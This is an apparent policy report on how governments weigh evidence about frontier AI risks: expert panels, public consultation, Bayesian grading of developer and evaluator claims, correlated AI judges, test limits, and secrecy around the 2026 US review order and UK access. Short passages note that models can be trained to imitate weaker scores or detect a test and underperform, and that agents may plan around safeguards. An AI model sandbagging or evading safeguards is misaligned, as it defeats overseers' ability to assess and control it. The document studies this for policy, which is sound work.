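The International AI Safety Report began with an agreement at the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate an advisory panel, but the independent experts who write the report, led by Yoshua Bengio, decide its contents. They deal with disagreement in the text, for example by giving several scenarios for 2030. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with two shorter updates in between. An official could use the report to learn what researchers know about jailbreaks in general, but not about Mythos Preview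 or the agent incidents of 2026, which came after the second edition.

The UN created its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. The Secretary-General recommends members and the General Assembly appoints them. According to the United Nations (2026), the 40 members came from more than 2,600 candidates, and Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) says the first report covers seven areas, from AI science to human rights and child safety. That breadth helps governments without their own experts, but leaves less room for detail on any one danger.

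The panel can also respond to events. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* describes the panel's September brief on the Hugging Face attack, published about two months after OpenAI disclosed the attack. The brief gives the same figures as METR's investigation, so it seems to add more interpretation than evidence. The panel concluded that safeguards may fail once agents can understand and plan around them.

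Fudan University describes the panel's job as recording where scientists agree and differ, without prescribing policy. Its members differ in public. Joelle Barral, a Google DeepMind executive on the panel, says in The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* that "investing in fear is not that helpful", while Bengio wanted to separate what scientists know from what they can plausibly extrapolate, which they still disagree about.

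The EU's rules would bar Barral from the EU's own panel. The UN's approach brings in someone who knows how a frontier developer works, but it makes the UN panel's independence harder to defend. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the panel also has close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Money from a shared donor is usually weaker grounds for suspicion than a salary from an AI company, but readers should know about both.

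*The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, describes a tension in every such body between governments, which want assessments that take account of politics, and scientists, who need freedom from political influence to be credible. Tony Oweke, who wrote it, represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. Those countries would have less reason to act on the advice of a panel they had no part in choosing, even if it were just as accurate.

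| | EU scientific panel | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the members | The Commission, after an open call | Governments and international bodies nominate advisers; independent experts write | The General Assembly, on the Secretary-General's recommendation |
| How it records disagreement | By majority vote on alerts, with no required record of minority views | In the text | In the text |
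| How long it takes | Almost a year to set up; two weeks for the AI Office to handle a complete alert | About a year between full editions | About five months from selection to first report; two months for a brief on one incident |
| What has followed | Questions to OpenAI and Anthropic | No particular decision that clearly resulted from it | No particular decision that clearly resulted from it |

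Leaders of 22 countries called for human control of AI on the day of the UN brief, but they must have negotiated their declaration beforehand. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy had a clearer effect. Governor Newsom had asked for the report, and within about four months of its publication he signed SB 53, which drew on it. Experts probably have more influence when a particular official with a decision to make has asked for their advice.

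The three bodies also share people. Bengio leads the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU panel. An official who finds the same warning in all three shouldn't count it as three independent opinions.

### Who answers an open call

The UN received more than 1,500 written submissions from governments, companies, civil society groups and individuals in every region before its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026. Anyone can respond to calls like this, but a large company can give its lawyers a month to write 40 pages, while a hospital's IT manager may not hear about the call or may have only an evening to write a response.

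The best evidence of how this affects policy comes from outside AI. In a 2006 study, the political scientists Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee examined almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 proposed US federal rules. Businesses sent more than half of them. Agencies tended to change their final rules in the direction businesses wanted, but not in the direction other groups wanted. The rules had attracted little public attention, so the result may not apply to a controversial AI law. Companies may also have persuaded officials with better evidence rather than pressure, which would be less worrying.

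Ordinary people can outweigh industry when large numbers of them care about an issue. Britain's consultation on copyright and AI drew about 11,500 responses, many from people in creative work, and only 3% of those who answered the main question supported the government's preferred option. Ministers later backed away from it. But the responses don't measure public opinion as a poll would, because people who feel strongly are much more likely to write. Officials should count the separate arguments and check the facts behind them. If 900 people send the same letter, it should count as one argument, though it also shows that someone can organise that many people.

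Some governments reserve seats on advisory bodies for different interests. The EU's Advisory Forum, which gives the Commission the views of industry, universities and civil society, has about 180 members. Eight are US industry organisations, including OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic (abeldantas, *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*). They hold only about 4% of the seats, but a few of these companies know far more about frontier models than the other members do. The Forum elected one co-chair from a company and another from a civil society group (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). This may stop industry from controlling the agenda, but it doesn't give smaller members the access to models or the staff that the large companies have.

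### What the public can add

Few members of the public can tell officials anything new about a frontier model's highest capabilities. They don't have access to unreleased models, and most lack the time and computing power to test public ones properly. Reading thousands of comments for clues about hacking ability would take staff away from methods more likely to uncover them. The exceptions are people with direct evidence, such as the researchers who counted the agents' edits on the German wiki. Officials need a year-round channel for these people rather than a six-week consultation.

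The public knows much more about what happens when a capability is used in the real world. After the Zero Energy test, Britain's cyber agency advised organisations to fix flaws within hours. But a hospital technician may know that a scanner's manufacturer has to approve every update, which takes three weeks. Such delays affect how much harm a hacking model could do and where a government should spend money, and AISI can't learn about them from its simulated network.

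People affected by a decision also have a claim to be heard, even if they know nothing about AI. Whether to accept a small risk of catastrophe in exchange for better medicine is partly a question of values, on which virologists have no special authority. A government that doesn't consult the public may find it harder to get people to accept a restriction or a risk. But the consultation has to come early enough to influence the decision, or people will reasonably conclude that it was for show.

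The Commission's draft form for assessing how high-risk AI systems affect fundamental rights is a good subject for an open call. Uuk reports that the Commission is taking comments until January 15, 2027, almost 11 months before organisations have to start using the form. It also invited organisations that will need the form to test it. A school or benefits office that tries it on a real system may find that nobody there can answer one of the questions, a problem AI researchers could easily miss.

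## Weighing inputs that disagree

When officials decide what to do about a model, they may have a report from its developer that it is safe and one from an evaluator that it is dangerous. Their analyst should first check whether the two reports really disagree. *Frontier Lag* (2026) points out that a claim about what a model can do is only a claim about one test set-up unless it comes with an account of how the testers elicited the capability. A developer that tested with safeguards on and an evaluator that tested with them off may both be right.

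If they do disagree, the analyst can grade each report and then work out how much it should change the odds.

### Grading the source and the claim

Intelligence services often have to weigh conflicting reports from informers. Many use the Admiralty code, which British naval intelligence developed during the Second World War. It rates the source on one scale and the claim on another. Dragos reproduces NATO's 2003 version online.

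| Source | Claim |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: no record to judge by | 6: truth cannot be judged |

An analyst bases the letter on the source's record and the number on how well the claim fits other information. A jailbreak reported by an unknown student starts as F6 and becomes F1 if government testers reproduce it. A claim gets a 1 only if the analyst is certain that the confirmation has a separate origin. Otherwise it gets a 2 at best, so matching results from two evaluators who ran the same benchmark don't justify a 1.

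It makes sense to grade a developer separately on each subject. *From Unreliable Sources*, a philosopher's critique of these methods, warns that an enemy can build a good record with true but trivial reports before telling one big lie. Even for an honest developer, being right about forty release dates doesn't justify an A for its claims about biological weapons.

People find the code hard to use as intended. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, tested 37 US Army captains who were finishing an intelligence course. Only about a quarter treated the two scales as independent. The rest expected a reliable source's claim to get a high accuracy grade too. In an earlier field exercise that Samet describes, 74% of all ratings were B2. The captains largely agreed on how to rank the combined grades, but not on what the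 words meant. Some thought a "possibly true" report had a 40% chance of being true, while others thought it had an 80% chance.

The code also has no rule for combining the two grades, or for deciding whether a B3 report from a developer outweighs a C2 report from an evaluator. The grades are useful for keeping a log, but an official who has to act needs a probability.

### From grades to a probability

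Zlotnick's *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* describes a method that the Central Intelligence Agency tested while Zlotnick was an analyst there. For each report, the analyst estimates how likely the report would be if a given claim were true, and how likely if the claim were false. If a country is twice as likely to move troops to a border when it is about to invade as when it isn't, news of troop movements doubles the odds of an invasion. A report that would be equally likely either way doesn't change the odds, however reliable its source.

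Suppose officials want to know whether a new model crosses a danger threshold, and they put the chance at 20% based on earlier models. The developer reports that the model doesn't cross it. Officials think the developer would report this 50% of the time if the model did cross the threshold and 95% of the time if it didn't. An evaluator then reports that the model does cross it. The evaluator would report this 70% of the time if the model did cross the threshold and 10% of the time if it didn't.

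Of 10,000 models like this one, 2,000 would cross the threshold and 8,000 would not. The developer would clear 1,000 of the models that cross it and 7,600 of those that don't. The evaluator would flag 700 of those 1,000 and 760 of those 7,600. In total, the developer would clear and the evaluator would flag 1,460 models, of which 700, or 48%, cross the threshold.

The same calculation is quicker with odds. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Multiplying by 50/95 for the developer's report and 70/10 for the evaluator's, in either order, gives odds of 0.92, or a 48% chance.

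If a second, equally accurate evaluator agrees that the model crosses the threshold, how much this strengthens the finding depends on how independent the two evaluators are.

| Reports so far | Models that cross | Models that don't | Chance of crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 8,000 | 20% |
| Developer says no | 1,000 | 7,600 | 12% |
| First evaluator says yes | 700 | 760 | 48% |
| Second evaluator agrees, fully independent | 490 | 76 | 87% |
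| Second evaluator agrees, but would repeat the first's answer half the time | 595 | 418 | 59% |
| Second evaluator agrees after running the same test | About 700 | About 760 | About 48% |

In the last row, the second evaluator has shown little more than that the first ran the test correctly.

Whether the difference between 48% and 87% matters depends on the decision. Officials who restrict any model with more than a 6% chance of danger, as in the earlier example, would restrict this one even if they had only the developer's reassurance, which leaves a 12% chance. But if the law lets them act only when danger is more likely than not, they need the second evaluator.

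Analysts should write down their estimates for each source before they see its report. Zlotnick warns that people judge a report's accuracy partly by whether it fits what they already believe. In 1962, an analyst who thought the Soviet Union would never be foolish enough to put missiles in Cuba had an easy reason to disbelieve refugees who said they had seen some.

### When several reports count as one

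Evaluators who work separately can still make the same mistakes. Many use the same public benchmarks, and if a benchmark leaves out the step where a model would help an attacker most, everyone who uses it misses that step. Developers can also cause shared errors by giving every evaluator the same restricted access.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) models how often two auditors miss the same fault. If each misses 20% of faults and their errors are independent, both miss the same fault 4% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5, that rises to 12%. If their errors match perfectly, it is 20%, and the second auditor adds nothing. Even auditors who share no tools may both miss the hardest faults.

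*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measures shared errors among AI judges, which are models that people use to grade other models' answers. It estimates how many independent judges a group is worth with the formula n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r), where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. Ten judges with an average correlation of 0.21 are worth 10 ÷ 2.89, or about 3.5, independent judges.

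The best judges' mistakes overlapped more. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, and each was right more than 90% of the time on the main benchmark. But when they were wrong, they were often wrong together, so the three counted as only about 1.4 independent judges. Adding five weaker open-weight judges to a group of six frontier ones raised the group's equivalent from 1.9 independent judges to 3.8.

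These judges were choosing the better of two answers, so officials can't assume that ten institutions are also worth 3.5. But the result suggests that evaluators who use AI to read transcripts, as METR did in its OpenAI investigation, may share errors even if they use different companies' models. Having people check a random sample of the transcripts would help catch them.

A long list of participants can also make a test's results look better confirmed than they are. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined three joint tests by an international network of ten AI safety institutes. The institutes that led each test also ran the models. In a 2025 test of AI agents, Kenya's institute wrote tasks about fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record of it running a model. Its work probably improved the test, since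 outsiders might not know how a Kenyan phishing message reads. But an official shouldn't count its name on the report as separate confirmation of the scores.

To find out how independent two reports are, an analyst can ask both teams the same questions:

- Which version of the model did they test, and with which safeguards?
- Who wrote the tasks, and who scored the answers?
- Did either team know the other's result?

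If two reports used the same model version, tasks and scoring, the analyst should count them as roughly one. *From Unreliable Sources* argues that if intelligence agencies had traced to their sources the reports of Iraqi weapons programmes before the 2003 war, they would probably have found that the reports led back to political organisations in the West.

Agreement on details is much stronger evidence than agreement on a yes or no. Even if two people are not very reliable, the chance that they independently guess the same seven-digit number is one in ten million. Two evaluators may both call a model dangerous by chance, but they are very unlikely to invent the same obscure attack, step for step. Detail from a single source lacks this corroboration. German and American intelligence believed an Iraqi defector known as Curveball partly because his stories about mobile weapons factories were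 so elaborate, although no independent witness supported them.

### What success and failure in a test prove

If a model breaks into a test network, it can do so, at least under those conditions. The result could still be wrong, for instance if the answer had leaked into the training data or a tester did the hard part. Repeating the test with new tasks rules out most such errors.

A model can fail an evaluation for many more reasons than it can pass one, including weak elicitation. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) quotes Barnett and Thiergart's conclusion that evaluations "can establish lower bounds on AI capabilities" but not upper ones. It also cites research showing that a developer can train a model to imitate the scores of a weaker one.

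When a model fails a capability test, an official can judge how strongly this suggests that it lacks the ability by asking for a positive control, in which the same test is run on a model known to have the ability. Kaur (2026) recommends this in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model has the ability, and the test never gives a false alarm. If the test detects the ability in only 30% of attempts on the control model, a failure by the new model lowers that chance to 15%. If the detection rate is 95%, a failure lowers it to about 1%. Kaur writes that AI laboratories often build such reference models but almost never report the results. A control can also mislead, because the new model may detect signs of a test and underperform when the older one did not.

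Tests for harmful answers are also limited by the number of prompts. Kaur calculates how often a model would get through 520 prompts without giving a harmful answer.

| How often the model really gives a harmful answer | Chance of a clean result on 520 prompts |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 prompts | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% |

A clean result is therefore strong evidence that harmful answers are uncommon, but very weak evidence that they never occur. Dividing 3 by the number of prompts gives an approximate upper limit on the true rate, with 95% confidence. Here the limit is about 0.6%, or roughly 1 in 170. It applies only to prompts like those in the test, and real attackers may write very different ones.

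The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes three kinds of assessment that its members use.

| Assessment | What testers do | Time and effort | How a reassuring result can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative capability | Compare the model's benchmark scores with those of an earlier model that the company considers safe | Days, mostly automated | Benchmarks often have only an indirect link to real harm |
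| Bottleneck | Test for an ability that experts think attackers lack, such as laboratory skill | A few days to a couple of weeks | Experts may choose the wrong ability, or attackers may combine several models |
| Threat simulation | Have people carry out a safe version of an attack, with and without the model | Extremely resource-intensive | A small study may miss a real effect |

The Forum treats threat simulation as the most direct measure of risk. If a benchmark is reassuring but a well-run simulation is alarming, officials should usually trust the simulation. If the benchmark is alarming but the simulation is reassuring, they should check how many people took part in the simulation before dismissing the benchmark.

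The Forum is an industry body, and its approach lets a company stop testing once a test that is easy to run gives a reassuring result. This saves effort on weak models, but the company also decides which earlier model counts as safe. If each new model scores slightly higher than the last, several small steps could add up to a large increase without anyone running a simulation. The Forum notes that many developers may decide in advance how large an increase, or how much elapsed time, should trigger fuller tests, and an official should ask to see those limits.

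The Forum also warns that a reassuring simulation result may come from a badly designed study. Its members would benefit if everyone took their safety results at face value, so the warning is more credible coming from the Forum than from a critic of the industry.

### Sources with something to gain

The worked example shows why a statement against interest counts for more. When the developer said that its model did not cross the threshold, the probability of a crossing fell only from 20% to 12%. If the developer had said that the model did cross it, the probability would have risen to 71%. The developer would admit a crossing half the time if it had happened but only 5% of the time if it had not, so an admission multiplies the odds by ten.

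The analyst has to identify the developer's interest correctly. A developer might exaggerate its model's hacking ability to impress customers, or to win support for rules that smaller rivals can't afford. If it would admit to the ability 25% of the time when the model lacks it, the admission raises the chance that the model has the ability only to 33%.

Several sources may also share an interest. *From Unreliable Sources* notes that much of the human testimony about Iraqi weapons came from the Iraqi opposition, which had reason to make the same claims whether or not they were true. The other companies that called the White House about Fable 5 may also have had such a reason. Because developers can choose what to disclose, the analyst should also estimate how likely a company was to publish a bad result.

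### Are the numbers invented?

One objection to the method is that nobody knows whether a developer would clear a dangerous model 50% or 70% of the time. Zlotnick reports that critics in the CIA objected that analysts would never agree on exact figures. Supporters replied that analysts who use words disagree just as much, but less visibly. An official who sides with the evaluator "on balance" is making an unstated assumption about how often each source is wrong.

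With numbers, other people can check those assumptions and see which ones matter.

| Changed assumption | Chance of crossing, instead of 48% |
|---|---|
| The starting chance is 5%, not 20% | 16% |
| The developer would clear 90% of models that cross, not 50% | 62% |
| The evaluator wrongly flags 30% of models that don't cross, not 10% | 23% |

An analyst with little time left should probably check how often the evaluator raises false alarms, for example by asking for its results on older models that turned out to be harmless. This would affect the analyst's assessment more than arguing about the developer's honesty.

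Analysts don't always need exact figures for how reliable their sources are. If two independent teams report the same obscure attack, the conclusion is the same whether an analyst thinks each team is right 60% or 90% of the time.

The reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because a minister who reads "48%" may think that somebody measured it. Zlotnick also accepts that the method only helps people combine their judgements, and can't correct a bad judgement about a single report. The CIA's tests were promising enough to justify more tests, but included too few real surprises to show that the method gave better warnings. The case for using the method on AI is that it makes mistakes easier to find, which is still a good reason when several agencies have to agree quickly.

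### What to write in the briefing

Samet's captains show why a word such as "possibly" needs a number beside it. Intelligence Community Directive 203 gives US intelligence agencies fixed ranges for such words: "unlikely" means 20–45%, "roughly even chance" 45–55%, "likely" 55–80% and "very likely" 80–95%. *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound* (van Gelder, 2019) summarises the directive as also requiring analysis to be objective, timely and independent of politics.

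A probability doesn't show how secure the estimate is. A 48% chance that rests on one evaluator's test is much less secure than a 50% chance that a coin lands heads. The briefing can show this by stating how much the next piece of evidence would change the estimate. In the example, there is about a 39% chance that a second, independent evaluator would agree with the first, which would raise the figure from 48% to 87%. If the second evaluator disagreed, the figure would fall to 23%.

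The briefing also needs a line for dissent, with the reason for it and a way to settle the matter. It could read:

> There is a roughly even chance (48%) that the model crosses the biological threshold. Confidence is low because this estimate depends heavily on one evaluator's test. An independent test could be ready by Friday and would move the figure to about 87% or 23%, depending on the result. The developer disagrees and puts the chance below 5%, because it believes the evaluator's tasks were in the model's training data. A test with new tasks would check this.

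A dissent should come directly below the judgement it disputes. In the US intelligence estimate on Iraq of October 2002, the State Department's analysts called the reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious", but their comment was in an annex, far from the passage about uranium. If the two views appear together, a minister can still choose the more convenient one but can't claim not to have seen the other.

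## Deciding what stays secret and who may see it

A briefing can include a dissent only if somebody who disagrees has seen the evidence. Secrecy limits who can see it, and governments keep a lot of their evidence about frontier AI secret.

Governments often have good reasons for secrecy. A developer is more willing to hand over an unreleased model and admit its flaws if its rivals won't find out. Agencies share intelligence more freely with people they trust not to expose their sources. And a published attack method helps criminals as much as defenders. But secrecy also shuts out people who might catch a mistake. For example, four researchers could count the agents' edits on the German wiki only because its edit history was public.

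Suppose a government's test of hacking ability has a fault. Each qualified person who studies the test has a 5% chance of noticing the fault and a 0.5% chance of leaking the test. Missing the fault does 100 units of harm.

| People who see the test | Chance that someone finds the fault | Chance of a leak | Expected loss if a leak costs 100 | Expected loss if a leak costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
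| 5 | 23% | 2.5% | 80 | 102 |
| 20 | 64% | 9.5% | 45 | 131 |
| 100 | 99% | 39% | 40 | 395 |

If a leak would do no more harm than the fault, the best of these choices is to show the test to 100 people. If a leak would do ten times as much harm, the best choice is to show it to five. Officials therefore need to decide separately about each piece of information. Leaking an attack method could do enormous harm, but leaking the date a review began would hardly matter.

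### The text of the 2026 order

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), to give the 2026 order its full title, describes a process with four steps:

1. Agencies develop a classified way to measure models' hacking abilities, and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. The NSA's director decides which models cross it, after consulting other officials.
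3. Developers that choose to take part can ask whether a model is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days.
4. Developers and the government together select "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, which get the model early.

The threshold concerns only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon isn't covered unless it is also good at hacking.

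The 30 days come before the developer gives the model to its trusted partners, who may get it well before the public does. The order does not limit how long a model can then stay with those partners. It also rules out reading any of this as a licensing requirement.

The government has strong reasons to classify the benchmark. Hickok (2026), a critic of the order, accepts in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that adversaries could use an unclassified benchmark to work out which attacks the government can and can't detect. A developer that knew the test questions could also train its model to fail them.

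The order doesn't require officials to keep the rest of the process secret, but it doesn't require them to publish the voluntary framework either. Some of what outsiders know about the framework's intended scope comes from a social media post by David Sacks, quoted in Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). Sacks wrote that the review was for models with "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", not for every new version. He added that the White House had cut the review from 90 days to 30 calendar days so that companies could fit it in with their other pre-release work.

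### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through a government review before the framework was ready. On June 26, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and told officials who they were. Reuters' *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access* reports that the company called this a short-term step that should not become the permanent standard. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, didn't object to extensive safety testing but wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

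On July 8, the administration gave OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The public got access to the model the next day. OpenAI has confirmed the request, but outsiders don't know what officials tested, what they found, or why 13 days was enough.

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the scheme is voluntary in name only, because two weeks earlier the government had used export controls to force Anthropic's models off the market. It can't prove that OpenAI would have suffered for refusing, but OpenAI had an obvious reason to fear it would. A company that is afraid to refuse a request is worse off than one facing a written rule, which it could at least challenge in court.

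The administration finished the framework around the start of August. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies went to Washington on August 4 to go over it. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reports that the White House planned to share the details only with participating companies. The White House declined to comment, so its reason for withholding the framework, as opposed to the benchmark, isn't public.

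Even so, *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told the companies that open-weight models were exempt, though the administration was considering including them. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after its release, so reviewing it beforehand matters more than it does for other models. A hospital or a foreign government that had read only the order would not have known about the exemption.

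The framework was still unpublished by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor a developer has to release the results of a review, or even say that one took place, though Altman said OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra and found the process "productive".

### What the critics want to know

De Mooy accepts that some technical details should be secret but wants the government to publish the criteria for secrecy so that developers can plan. De Mooy also wants it to publish the time limits and a way to appeal.

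The lack of a defined review clock matters because developers often keep changing a model until its release. Suppose a developer submits a model on October 1 and an improved version on October 20. If the 30 days start again, the review could last until November 19. If they don't, testers get only 11 days with the version that people will use. De Mooy proposes a maximum period, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a named legal power. That is a good default, but the clock should stop while officials wait for something the developer has promised them, so that a slow reply doesn't make it easier to release a dangerous model.

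An appeal requires a written explanation and a reviewer outside the NSA. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and applies it, so an error in the standard may go unnoticed. Hickok adds that the order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress or give a role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

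Choosing the trusted partners also creates an opportunity for favouritism. De Mooy says that roughly 100 organisations have access and that there are no published criteria for joining them. An analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned in Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* that the government could use the selection against companies it is in conflict with. There is no public evidence that it has. But if a bank applied and heard nothing, neither the bank nor a journalist could tell whether it had been rejected for failing a security check or for displeasing an official.

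Organisations on both the left and the right have objected, and they jointly asked the administration to release the framework, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

The review also creates a security risk. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that federal systems could become a target if they hold sensitive details about models. Classification reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, and a foreign spy service is more likely than a university researcher to get past it.

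### The halt to CAISI's public assessments

The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that days after President Trump signed the order, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story.

AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research, but the reason is harder to confirm. If it stopped only so that agencies could carry out the order, publication should have resumed soon after they finished the framework in August.

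CAISI's reports were useful to people without security clearances. *CAISI Letter* (Budd, 2026) cites CAISI's work on security flaws in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, which helped businesses decide whether to use them. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, supports the NSA's part in testing but asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible. This division of work is reasonable because the NSA can keep its hacking tests secret while CAISI warns, for example, a hospital that a model it can already download has a security flaw.

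The centre has also lost some of its independence. Now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, it has no permanent leader. Two former officials told AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Some people think this could bring the centre more influence and money, while others fear that the White House could alter or mute its findings. Nobody has shown that the White House has done so. But when a tester publishes nothing, outsiders can't compare its original findings with what officials later say about them.

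### Britain's missing model

Secrecy between friendly governments can also leave one of them without evidence. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a British minister telling the House of Lords that AISI had access to both Mythos and Fable before their release in June. On September 1, Anthropic released a newer model, Mythos 5.1, to approved partners only, and AISI had not tested it. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says Anthropic gave no public explanation and that British officials feared American companies were turning protectionist.

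Later that month, Anthropic released Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share these models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official defended the request, saying "they're American companies and this has been our policy with every new frontier model".

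In October, LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* relayed a Telegraph report that Washington had restored access after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Narayan then confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, but named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The reports of a US request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so naming a Google model didn't confirm that AISI had access to their latest models.

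| Claim | Evidence | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| AISI did not have Mythos 5.1 when it came out | AISI's director wrote to MPs that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the US had it | Confirmed |
| AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, at about the same time | AISI's director and the Cabinet Office | Confirmed |
| The US asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back their later September models | Politico's unnamed sources, and an unnamed US official who defended the policy | Probably true |
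| A US request was also the reason AISI didn't get Mythos 5.1 | LBC's account; no explanation from Anthropic | Suspected |
| AISI has regained access | Narayan's statement, and AISI's later results for early versions of Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra | Confirmed for those models |

AISI's early access to Astra is consistent with the official's claim, because the US may have finished its own tests first. The order's text would also support such a policy, since it puts the US government ahead of "other trusted partners". Axios could not establish whether those partners can include foreign governments.

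The order of testing matters because full tests are slow. If the US takes 30 days and AISI then needs five weeks, the release has to wait 65 days. Few developers would agree to that, so AISI would have to skip its slower tests or finish them after the release. If both governments tested at the same time, the model would be ready for release in five weeks.

Putting AISI second may also be bad for American security. Developers have credited AISI with finding several flaws in recent models, and CAISI with none. TNW reports that Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the Mythos 5.1 decision a "worrying precedent". Sharing a model with a foreign institute does give spies one more place to steal the results from, but the same is true of the private partners that did get the model.

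In September, Britain couldn't buy Mythos 5.1 and test it, as it could a product on general sale, and had to rely on poorer evidence. It could read what Anthropic published, ask American officials for a summary, or draw conclusions from Mythos 5 and from Fable 5.1, which came out on the same day as Mythos 5.1. Each of these sources could mislead. An American summary, for example, might leave out the test conditions that British officials would need to interpret a low score.

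When AISI is shut out, countries that rely on Britain for evidence lose information too, because what they learn depends on what Washington lets Britain see. Britain's technology secretary said many countries were "extremely interested" in learning from AISI's work after it tested Mythos in April (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026).

The EU has legal powers instead. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI, contrasts the classified American threshold with the AI Act's published rules, which let the AI Office demand information and evaluate models itself. But RUSI says developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. The EU's cyber agency began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after months of talks, by which time Mythos 5.1 was already out.

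Britain could pass a similar law, though it might be hard to enforce against a company that can withhold its best model from the British market. A country without its own frontier developer may learn more through good relations with Washington than through a statute. According to The Indian Express, Narayan acknowledged the weakness of this position and said that a country relying on another's technology has to be "clear-eyed" about how long any arrangement will last.

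The British government also withholds information about its testing. When asked in January which companies had given AISI early access, Narayan replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on the models it tests, according to UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Liam Byrne, who chairs a House of Commons committee, complained to AISI in September that it had taken almost two months to answer a request for a meeting and had then offered a date when MPs would be away (Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). A list of tested models would have shown those MPs that Mythos 5.1 was not on it.

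### Two cryptography disclosures in one week

On November 30, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, which protects data using math problems about high-dimensional grids and is meant to resist quantum computers. An internal Claude model found the results. One paper describes a new attack, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. The Record's *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) reports that a computer program checked the proofs.

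The attack is a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems much faster than anyone had expected. It might not matter in practice, since it could work only on problems with a structure that real systems don't use, or still need more steps than any machine could run. Outsiders could check this because they had the whole method. A panel of cryptographers concluded in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the US quantum-resistant standards for exchanging keys and signing messages. The panel expected the attack to improve, but advised organisations to keep moving to those standards. On December 3, the US standards agency NIST said in its *NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* (2026) that it remained confident in them.

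Two days later, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods, but said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the newer post-quantum standards were unaffected.

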